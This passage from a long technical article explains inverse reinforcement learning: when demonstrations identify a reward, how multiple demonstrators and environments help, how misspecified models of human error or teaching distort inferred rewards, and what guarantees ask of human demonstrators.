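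Now the company builds a wall between the loading bay and the south-east cell. Under reward A, the robot should go north and then east, which still earns 8. Under reward B, it should push east against the wall, which keeps it in the loading bay and earns 5 points each time. It collects 200 points by the end of the run but never delivers the parcel.

### When a harmless bonus stops being harmless

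Reward B comes from reward A by *potential-based shaping*. Each cell has a number Φ, called its potential, which here is 6 for the south-east cell and 0 for the others. Each move earns a bonus equal to the potential of the new cell minus that of the old one, and these bonuses cancel over a whole route from the bay to the mailroom. With a discount factor γ, the bonus for moving from cell s to cell s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

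*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. The wall doesn't contradict this proof, which applies when the bonus depends on the cell the robot actually reaches. A robot that bumps into the wall would then get no bonus, because it reaches no new cell. Reward B instead attaches the bonus to the action "east from the loading bay", which led to the south-east cell only on the old floor.

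On a single floor, the two ways of writing the bonus are equivalent, so a learner that infers a reward for each state and action cannot detect that this reward depends on the walls. The reward is also ambiguous for reasons other than shaping. Recordings provide little information about cells the operator never entered, and if the operator always takes the best action, they don't show how much better it is than the alternatives.

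### What one demonstrator reveals

To remove the last of these problems, most of the theory assumes a demonstrator who chooses somewhat at random, in a task that never ends and has discounted rewards. The demonstrator maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how varied they are. It then takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ),

where Q and V include the entropy bonus. If λ is 1 and the operator goes north three times as often as east, north must be worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than east. People's mistakes need not follow this formula.

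Under this assumption, Cao and colleagues describe the feasible set exactly. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward that explains the policy and has v as its optimal value function:

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The last two terms are a shaping bonus with potential −v, so shaping is the only ambiguity left, but it is a large one. On the 100-cell floor, a reward consists of 400 numbers, one for each move in each cell. The policy fixes 300 of them, and the other 100 stay free no matter how many trips the operator records.

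### Adding a second demonstrator

A demonstrator's choice leaves the reward ambiguous because it reflects both the immediate reward and the value of what comes later. Comparing demonstrators with different discount factors can separate the two. Suppose that, compared with turning north, turning east earns x more immediately and y more one step later, with no difference after that. If a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 values east 3.8 points more than north and one with γ = 0.5 values it 3 points more, then x + 0.9y = 3.8 and x + 0.5y = 3, so x and y are both 2.

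Different dynamics can also help identify the reward, because a bonus that cancels on one floor may not cancel on another. A recording from the floor with the new wall rules out reward B, which would have the operator push against the wall. Cao and colleagues prove that the exact policies of two demonstrators with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant if any bonus that shaping can produce in both settings, even from two different potentials, is the same for every state and action. The settings may differ in dynamics, discount factor or both. The constant doesn't matter in a task that never ends, but it can in a task that ends on arrival, since adding 2 to every move would reward the operator for taking longer.

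Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to calculate whether this condition holds and proved that it is necessary as well as sufficient. The designer puts the two sets of transition probabilities side by side in a matrix, which for the 100-cell floor has 400 rows and 200 columns. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when 199 of the columns are linearly independent (the matrix has rank 199).

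One new wall falls far short of that. It rules out only potentials that differ between the cells on either side of it, so 99 of the 100 free numbers remain and the rank is 101. A small change that affects every cell is much more informative. If the wheels slip 20% of the time on the second floor instead of 10%, the rank is 199. Rolland and colleagues confirmed this kind of result on a 100-cell grid where moves went astray at random. They recovered the reward up to a constant from two demonstrators with different amounts of randomness, and also from two with different discount factors on the same grid.

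*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, 2016) gives an algorithm for a learner that can design environments freely. The number of environments it needs grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the accuracy.

### Transfer without knowing the whole reward

Some parts of a reward can never be identified. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the robot doesn't affect. A bonus for sunny days changes none of the robot's decisions, so no number of demonstrators can reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that depends only on its own past. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot can't affect the weather.

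A weaker condition is enough for transfer to one particular environment. Every reward that fits the existing demonstrators leads to an optimal policy there if and only if another demonstrator in that environment would add no information about the reward. The designer can check this from the dynamics, without collecting extra demonstrations.

In a test on a windy grid, the state included the wind direction, and each demonstrator faced a different distribution of winds. The reward never became identifiable, but the reward inferred from four demonstrators produced the optimal policy under winds that none of them had faced. Further demonstrators added nothing. Rolland and colleagues suspect that four was enough because of the number of possible wind directions.

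The same pattern appeared in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With two demonstrators, the rank was 552, short of the 799 required for identification, but the condition for transfer still held for a third firm whose productivity fluctuated much more. When the reward was restricted to a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), two demonstrators were enough to determine it exactly.

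### When the environments are too similar

The rank condition assumes that the demonstrators' policies are known exactly, but a learner has only a finite number of recordings. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how much this matters with an example that we can picture as two rooms and two buttons. The true reward is 1 for each step in the east room. In one environment, the buttons do nothing, and the robot's next room is the west one 75% of the time. In the other, this probability is 25%, but pressing one of the buttons in the west room raises it by β.

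The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But if β is small, the opposite reward, which penalises the east room, fits both demonstrators' behaviour almost perfectly. With β = 0.01, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the second demonstrator avoids the bad button only 50.2% of the time. By a standard approximation, an observer would need to see about 130,000 presses in the west room to establish with 95% confidence which button this demonstrator prefers.

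The mistake sharply reduces the robot's reward in a third environment, where the robot can choose to stay in the east room. A robot with the opposite reward leaves whenever it can. If it always takes the action it rates best, its discounted reward is about 5, compared with 9.5 for a robot with the true reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The shaping bonuses for each environment form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards, and the true reward lies where two such subspaces, shifted to fit the demonstrations, cross. If they are nearly parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way, just as a surveyor locates a tower badly from two sightings in almost the same direction. Let θ be the second principal angle between the subspaces. (The smallest angle is always zero because both contain the constant rewards.) If both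 demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, its loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (c sin²(θ/2)),

where c depends on the problem. Halving a small angle makes this bound about four times as large.

They also prove that a reward inferred from a single demonstrator transfers approximately to environments with similar dynamics. Similar dynamics therefore help when a learner uses one demonstrator's reward in a nearby environment, but hurt when it combines two demonstrators to infer a reward that transfers to any environment.

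In tests on another windy grid, one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. As the wind grew stronger, the angle increased and the inferred reward worked better under a south wind and on a windless grid with relabelled actions. The tests used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each demonstrator. The theoretical bound is useless for estimating how many demonstrations a designer needs, because with four actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards of at most 1, two of the factors in 1/c alone multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵.

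### Choosing one reward from the set

Sometimes the learner has recordings from only one environment but must act in another. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three approaches. The learner can pick any feasible reward and assume it is the true one, guard against the worst feasible reward, or minimise its average loss over all feasible rewards. They prefer the third as a compromise between too much optimism and too much caution.

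Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, minimising the average loss amounts to planning with the average reward, or *centroid*. The average depends on how the designer weights the rewards. Even treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal. Lazzati and Metelli choose weights that remove this bias in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

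For an optimal demonstrator who never varies, the resulting centroid assigns 1 to each demonstrated action in the states the demonstrator visited and 0 to every other action there. The algorithm gives all actions in unvisited states the same intermediate value, which is 1/4 if there are four actions. For the partly random demonstrator described above, the centroid is ln π(a | s), up to scale.

The learner can compute this from recordings alone. If the operator's behavior doesn't change and the route can pass through 40 cells, each on at least a tenth of trips, then 67 sufficiently long trips are enough to find the exact centroid with 95% confidence.

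The centroid needs little data, but it can still describe the goal poorly. Suppose the operator in the four-cell example always went north first, and a new wall now blocks that move. Pushing north in the loading bay still earns 1 per step, the highest reward available, so the robot pushes against the wall for the whole run. Lazzati and Metelli found a similar tendency in simulations on 10-by-10 grids. When they reversed the effects of the four movement actions, the learner mostly tried to repeat the operator's actions in the cells the operator had visited. This may be the best policy on average over their weighted set, but it is close to the copying that inverse reinforcement learning was meant to improve on.

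### Choosing where to demonstrate

If the designer can easily change the environment, it is better to collect demonstrations that shrink the set of possible rewards. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environment for each demonstration from a fixed list. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner estimates how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour in each environment would respond to a change in the weights. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where behaviour depends most on the weights that are still uncertain.

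These estimates need a rough idea of the reward, so the learner first goes through all the listed environments in turn. After this warm-up, its loss on them shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are listed. In an unlisted environment, the learner may have an additional loss that more demonstrations cannot reduce, because some weights that matter there do not affect behaviour in any listed environment.

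Villin and colleagues tested this on random environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner received 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, and the researchers measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. In the "evenly varied" lists, every pair of environments differed substantially, while the "unevenly varied" lists mixed similar and unusual ones. The table gives average losses multiplied by 100.

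| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, inferring a reward did worse than copying actions on both kinds of list. Inferring a reward became worthwhile once the demonstrations came from several environments. Choosing them carefully mattered most when some were nearly redundant.

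In a second test, the learner could choose among 100 mazes with 49 cells each. When it chose actively from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that all the other cells were equally rewarding. The version without a warm-up did best in both tests, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

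A teacher who knows the reward can plan all the teaching in advance. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) also use rewards that are weighted sums of features. They consider four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons of two routes, corrections of a route and emergency stops. Each piece of feedback rules out some weights. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves ambiguity if another environment allows trade-offs between features that the first does not. For example, if every route on a floor crosses exactly one ramp, no feedback there can reveal how much crossing a ramp lowers the reward.

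HSCOT lists every constraint on the weights that feedback in the training environments could provide. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered, then picks individual pieces of feedback from the chosen environments in the same way. In a small example with five pieces of feedback, all of one kind, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most, because each one compares the chosen action with all the alternatives at each step. Comparisons narrowed them most when feedback was unlimited, because they can also rank two bad routes.

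Larian and colleagues generated 50 environments in each of two grid domains, held out ten for testing and repeated the experiment ten times. In the simpler domain, HSCOT's learner had no loss on the held-out environments with any kind of feedback, while a learner given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did have some loss. HSCOT also used slightly fewer environments, averaging 4.3 instead of 5.2 with demonstrations, for example. They report losses near zero in the other domain, where the learner had to avoid lava, but the maps for it show an average loss of 0.188 with emergency stops and zero with the other three kinds of feedback.

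HSCOT needs the true weights and the dynamics of every training environment to choose which feedback to give. An operator who cannot state the weights would need a method like Villin and colleagues', in which the learner picks the environment and the operator only has to drive.

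## What changes when the teacher is a person?

Even an operator who only has to drive makes mistakes, some of them systematic. People also care about things the designer never listed, and they behave differently when they know a learner is watching.

A teacher's mistakes matter more when the learner has to infer the goal from demonstrations, because it treats every mistake as evidence of what the teacher wants. In the 2010 protocol of Walsh and colleagues, demonstrations include the rewards, so a teacher that used unreliable actions half the time slowed the learner down but didn't mislead it about the goal.

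### Random errors

The usual model of human error is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), as with Cao and colleagues' partly random demonstrator, but with β in place of 1/λ. If β is 0, the operator picks at random. As β grows, the operator picks the best action more often, and serious errors become much rarer than minor ones.

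With only two actions, the logarithm of the odds between them equals β times the gap in their values. Suppose the delivery robot's operator can drive through a puddle or take a dry detour with two extra moves. A move costs 1 and a wet cell costs 5, so the detour is better by 3. If β is 1, the operator takes the detour on 95% of trips. The learner knows what a move costs and has to infer the cost of a wet cell. The table shows what it concludes under three assumptions about β. (On a grid, a detour always adds an even number of moves.)

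| Assumed β | Inferred advantage of the detour | Inferred cost of a wet cell | Longest detour the robot will take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 6 extra moves |
| 1 (correct) | 3 | 5 | 4 extra moves |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 extra moves |

A learner that assumes β = 3 models the operator as careful, so it infers from the occasional drive through the puddle that puddles cost little. On a floor where the detour adds four moves, the robot drives through the puddle and loses a point on every trip. With more recordings, its estimate settles more firmly on the wrong cost. The error would be harmless if the learner also had to infer the cost of a move, because a wrong β would then scale both costs by the same factor and leave the best route unchanged.

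Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how far a small error in the model of the person can distort the inferred reward. For tasks with continuous actions, they first construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the learner's model in every state, and for whom every recorded action is the most likely one. The squared error in the reward's parameters still exceeds half the largest possible value. They doubt that this case would occur in practice, because the construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the recordings.

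Their second result assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, with some constant c. Roughly, once raising a parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, between the person's behaviour and the model, averaged over the states the person visits. In the puddle example with an assumed β of 3 and possible costs from 0 to 5, the bound is about 425, while the actual squared error is 4. The theorem shows that the error vanishes as the model becomes exact, but gives little information about its size before that. Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation task in which the concavity assumption fails.

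Noisy rationality is a poor default model of some people. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared several kinds of irrational demonstrator in simulation. When the learner knew which kind it was observing, irrationality sometimes made the reward easier to infer. When the learner always assumed noisy rationality with β = 10, the wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, one short-sighted demonstrator looked at most four steps ahead, so it went to a nearby reward without noticing a distant one. The learner concluded that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more, because a noisily rational person would choose it only in that case.

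The learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they cannot judge the cheaper one on its merits. A learner that assumes the shopper could judge both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, under the true reward, the person's choice is the worst of all the options the learner thinks they had, so the learner moves strongly towards the opposite reward.

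### Errors that follow a pattern

A learner could correct for a person's short-sightedness if it knew how that person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the learner cannot discover this from behaviour alone.

They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner can observe only the policy, p(R), and many pairs produce the same policy. Suppose the operator drives through a puddle on every trip. Each row of the table gives a planner and a reward that together produce exactly this behavior.

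| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finds the best route | Puddles don't matter |
| Looks only one step ahead | Puddles matter, but the operator notices them too late |
| Drives this route whatever the reward | Zero everywhere, or anything else |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the operator makes and 0 for all others |
| Finds the worst route | The exact opposite of the reward in the first row |

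Watching the operator on more floors removed much of the ambiguity about the reward in the work of Cao and colleagues and of Rolland and colleagues, because they knew how their demonstrators planned. It does not help when the teacher is a person whose planning is unknown, because for any reward and any behaviour on any number of floors, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

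The possible loss is large. Let R be the reward with the largest difference in value between its best and worst policies, and call that difference D. The best policy for R is the worst for −R, and vice versa, so any policy's losses under R and −R add up to D. At least one of those losses is therefore D/2 or more, and the learner cannot rule out either reward from behaviour alone.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. A short addition that applies the planner to the reward turns any program for the true pair into a program for the operator's policy. Another short addition turns that into a program for the pair in the third or fourth row. These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest available. Reversing the signs of both planner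 and reward also takes only a few symbols, so the opposite reward is about as simple as the true one.

The explanation people would accept as reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify every bias in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture that rests on informal arguments. The formal results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description.

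The fourth row closely resembles Lazzati and Metelli's reward centroid for a demonstrator who never varies.

The available responses add an assumption that does not come from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. Owain Evans and others, for example, assumed specific biases such as short-sighted planning, then inferred the biases and preferences together. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and others proposed in 2019 to learn the planner from demonstrations of similar tasks, but concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions that a designer could try to build in. But these judgements differ between cultures, and even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

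Even a mild assumption about how people plan can rule out some rewards. If the operator does better than random driving by their own standards, the zero reward is wrong, because all policies do equally well under it. The opposite reward is also wrong, because the operator does worse than random under it. The reward in the fourth row is still possible. The argument proves that a learner needs some assumption about how people plan, but not that the assumption has to be detailed.

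### Preferences outside the reward class

A careful operator without any biases can still mislead a learner whose reward class omits something the operator cares about. Suppose the rewards in the class depend only on moves and wet cells, and all of them penalize moves. On 18 of 20 trips, the operator takes a detour with four extra moves to keep away from a meeting room. Both routes are dry, so every reward in the class rates the detour as worse. A learner with a fixed β can only explain the trips by shrinking the move penalty almost to zero, which will spoil its routes elsewhere. A learner that also estimates β gets a best fit of β = 0, which describes an operator who picks routes at random and is a sign that the class is missing something.

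*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a general test. The learner keeps a probability for every combination of feature weights and β. It considers only weight vectors of length 1, because otherwise it could offset larger weights with a smaller β without changing any prediction. If β is low for every weight vector, no reward in the class explains the person well. The robot can then ask for clarification, ignore the input or rely on its prior.

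Twelve people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward class had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The researchers asked the participants to demonstrate different preferences.

| What people demonstrated | Was the feature in the class? | What the learner inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
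| Keep away from the person's body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that the person was avoiding the laptop |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | An unclear answer from a single demonstration, and the right weights from all 12 together |

In the third case, some people happened to stay away from both the laptop and their own body, so their behavior fit a known feature even though they had another reason for it. The same would happen with the operator's detour if there were a puddle on the direct route. The problem is worse for larger hypothesis classes, because a rich class contains a reward that fits almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues expect that it would then take many varied demonstrations to show that no single reward fits them all.

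In the last case, people lowered the cup gradually, but the formula for the feature gave the best score to pushing it down to the table at once and keeping it there, so their demonstrations looked like noise. A low β can mean that a feature is missing, that the person is clumsy or that a feature doesn't measure what its name suggests, and β alone doesn't show which.

In a further study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it while it moved. In the two of four tasks where the robot lacked the feature they wanted to correct, a learner that estimated its confidence ended up closer to the desired movement than one that treated every push as reliable. When the robot had the feature, the two did not differ significantly. People noticed fewer unwanted changes with the first learner but did not rate it significantly better at understanding or completing the task, which makes sense because it could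 detect that a feature was missing but not add it.

### Showing a task and doing it

Someone who knows that a learner is watching may deliberately choose an inefficient route. In 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled this by starting with an observer who assumes noisy rationality and updates its beliefs about the reward after watching a route. A person who is showing the task picks a route with probability

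P(route | R) ∝ P(R | route)^α,

where P(R | route) is the observer's belief in the true reward R after watching the route, and α measures how strongly the person favours informative routes.

In the first experiment, 60 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their route without knowing the goal. Two of the goals had routes that clearly distinguished them from the others, and each of these goals came up three times. People in the second group took such a route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 in the first group.

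The second experiment, with another 60 people, used a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, so a direct route across them gave no information about the colours. People only doing the task took efficient routes. People showing it crossed several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, but the two groups earned about the same number of points.

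Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not account for whether a person was trying to teach. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from the routes of people who were showing the task. Trying to teach can therefore help even when the learning algorithm does not take that intention into account.

### Choosing what to show

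An operator who wants to teach well can still miss the most informative demonstrations, which involve close decisions. If the operator takes a dry detour of four extra moves to avoid a wet cell, the penalty for a wet cell must be at least 4. If they drive through a wet cell when the detour would add six moves, the penalty is at most 6. Together, these two trips show that the penalty is between 4 and 6. Trips on a dry floor would reveal nothing about it, however many the operator made.

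Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, wrote a program that teaches by repeatedly picking the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining feature weights. In four navigation tasks, a learner that received optimal demonstrations from random starting points needed 8 to 16 times as many demonstrations to do about as well as a learner taught by the program.

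They then tested 80 people recruited online, with ten in each combination of task and instructions. Half were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half also received general advice, such as to show the robot all types of terrain and to pick starting points where the alternative routes were good options too. Of the 40 people who received the advice, 17 taught optimally, compared with 5 of the 40 who didn't.

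The table gives the average share of possible weights that still fitted the demonstrations, so lower is better.

| Task | Without advice | With advice | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two terrains with equal costs | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| One terrain ten times as costly | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Two equally valuable goals | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
| One goal twice as valuable | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

With ten people per group, only the improvement in the second row was statistically significant. The test was also easier than real teaching because the software drew the optimal path from whichever cell a person clicked. People chose where to start but could not make a mistake on the way. Blindfolding demonstrators is another way to change what they show.

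A teacher can do more by following the learner's progress. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) describes a teacher that checks the learner's current policy before each demonstration and chooses the demonstration that will move the learner's reward weights closest to the target. If the available demonstrations are rich enough, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. But this teacher is a program that has an optimal policy and access to the learner's weights and update rule. A second version needs only a rough estimate of the learner's policy and did nearly as well in a driving simulator, though the guarantee does not cover it. A driving instructor does something similar when they notice that a student can't park and demonstrate parking, but they don't calculate the effect on the student's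 reward weights.

### When it backfires to assume that a person is teaching

If people choose informative demonstrations, a learner that accounts for this could draw stronger conclusions. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) examine what happens when the learner is wrong about whether the person is teaching. A *literal* learner assumes that the person is just doing the task, while a *pedagogic* learner assumes that the person is demonstrating the task to teach it.

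Suppose two equally short routes lead to the mailroom, one of them across a carpet, and the robot thinks the carpet is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If the carpet is allowed, an operator who is only delivering parcels crosses it half the time, while an operator who is teaching always crosses it to show that it is allowed. The robot sees one trip that avoids the carpet. A literal learner, which assumes the operator is only delivering parcels, assigns probability 2/3 to the carpet being forbidden. A pedagogic learner, which assumes the operator is teaching, is certain that it is forbidden. If the operator was teaching, the literal learner is right but less confident than it should be. If the operator was only delivering a parcel, the pedagogic learner is certain of something that has a one-in-three chance of being false.

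Milli and Dragan prove that the second mismatch is never the better one. Let U(person, learner) be the result that the two achieve together. Then

U(teaching, pedagogic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(doing, literal) ≥ U(doing, pedagogic).

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic learner is the best response to a person who is teaching. The second holds because a person who is teaching adapts to the literal learner and does at least as well as someone who doesn't adapt. The third holds because the literal learner is the best response to a person who is doing the task without teaching. So on any task, a literal learner paired with a person who is teaching does at least as well as a pedagogic learner paired with a person who isn't.

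They tested both learners on the routes from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. As predicted, the pedagogic learner did worse with people who were doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were showing it. But the literal learner did slightly better even with people who were showing the task, the situation the pedagogic learner was designed for, though this difference was not significant.

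This is partly because people differ. The model of doing was the better fit for 89.7% of the people told to do the task, but the model of showing was the better fit for only 70.0% of those told to show it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% followed the model of showing, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pedagogic learner was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must depart from the model in other ways too.

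A more accurate model of people would not necessarily help the learner. Milli and Dragan replaced the model of showing with a mixture of showing and doing, which predicted people's routes much better, but the learner's inferences did not improve. They illustrate how this can happen with two possible rewards, A and B, and three kinds of route. The first occurs only under A and the third only under B, so only the second is ambiguous. Three of the nine recorded routes are of the second kind, one from a person with reward A and two from people with reward B.

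One model matches the frequencies in the recorded routes exactly and makes the second kind of route equally likely under both rewards. Another model makes the third kind too rare under reward B, and the second kind twice as likely under B as under A. The first model gives the recorded routes four times the likelihood that the second does, but predicting how often the third kind occurs doesn't help the learner, because that kind reveals the reward anyway. For the three ambiguous routes, the first model gives the correct rewards a joint probability of 12.5%, and the second gives them 14.8%. The second does better here because the learner starts out treating A and B as equally likely, although six of the nine routes come from people with reward B, and the model's error happens to make up for this. This result is compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound, because a better model lowers the limit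 on the error without necessarily lowering the error itself.

### Learning a reward when nobody is optimal

The methods above model how people depart from the best policy. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of it, without modeling why people make mistakes. Someone specifies a limit εₖ for each demonstrator k, and the learner keeps every reward under which that demonstrator's average reward is within εₖ of the best possible. The average gives earlier steps more weight, and the rewards for all states and actions add up to 1 so that the limits have a fixed scale. With several demonstrators, the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the limits.

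Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/z, where α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs that nobody has demonstrated, and z is the number of pairs already demonstrated. If 40 pairs have been demonstrated and the new demonstrator spends half its time on new ones, a limit below 0.0125 guarantees that the set shrinks.

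The aim is to recover rewards under which the truly optimal policy, which nobody demonstrated, is optimal or nearly so. Kim and colleagues prove that this can be done in two situations, provided the declared limits are true. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators visits each state and takes each action about as often as the optimal policy does. In the second, which is more surprising, every demonstrator may be poor, as long as together they rule out every seriously wrong reward.

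Suppose an operator falls 0.09 short of the optimal policy under the true reward, and the declared limit is 0.10. Under some wrong reward, that same policy falls 0.02 short of the best possible but still beats the operator by at least 0.09. The operator then falls at least 0.11 short, which is over the limit, so the learner discards the wrong reward. With a declared limit of 0.30, the learner would keep it. Operators can therefore perform poorly, but someone has to know fairly precisely how far short they fall.

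In the first test, 20 programs crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each program could use only one portal. The researchers declared a limit of 0.1 for all of them and measured how far the optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For a method based on noisy rationality, it only fell from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method rewarded the long routes that most of the programs took.

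The second test used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and five demonstrators, each able to use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The learned model had to score a fully correct answer above one with at most one wrong step. It did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The method based on noisy rationality averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

All these demonstrators were programs with clearly defined gaps in their knowledge. A person's limit would have to come from somewhere else, and like any normative assumption, it cannot come from the demonstrations alone. If nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking the results. The limits never exclude a reward that is the same for every action, because every policy is optimal under it. The algorithm therefore picks, from the rewards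 the limits allow, the one under which the demonstrators outperform a weak baseline, such as random actions, by the widest margin. This choice assumes that people do better than chance, the same assumption that ruled out the zero reward and the opposite reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

### What the guarantees ask of a person

The main guarantees often require a person to be predictable, to be available for questions, or to act only on information the learner can also obtain. Few of them require the person to be an optimal demonstrator.

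| Guarantee | What it asks of the demonstrator | Can a person meet this? |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's matching of feature expectations | To care only about the listed features | Roughly, if the designer has thought of the important ones |
| Walsh and colleagues' bound on traces | To do better than the learner whenever a trace is due, and to watch every episode | Yes for short tasks, as with the Lego robot |
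| Juba and colleagues' safe action models | To complete the task, however inefficiently, with nothing missing from the recording | Yes, if the sensors are reliable |
| Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitation | To follow one of the candidate policies exactly, and to be available at every step | Exact agreement is unlikely, and constant availability is tiring |
| Foster and colleagues' bound without the horizon | To follow a policy in the class and always act the same way in the same state | Rarely |
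| Joshi and colleagues' weighted vote | To give only correct answers, or to have a known limit on mistakes | Yes, where somebody can check the answers |
| DAgger and OVI | To say what to do in states the learner reaches | Yes, but not as often as OVI's bound requires |
| Song and colleagues' bound for hidden information | To act on facts the learner can usually work out | Often not, because people notice things that sensors miss |
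| Zisselman and colleagues' bound for new tasks | To act nearly optimally while using little information about the particular task | Yes, with a suitable blindfold |
| Rolland and colleagues' test for a unique reward | To be noisily rational with a known β in at least two suitable settings | Only approximately, because people's errors follow patterns |
| Kamalaruban and colleagues' fast teaching | To know the learner's reward weights and how it updates them | No |
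| Kim and colleagues' recovery from poor demonstrators | To have a true and fairly tight limit on their shortfall | Only if somebody can measure their performance independently |
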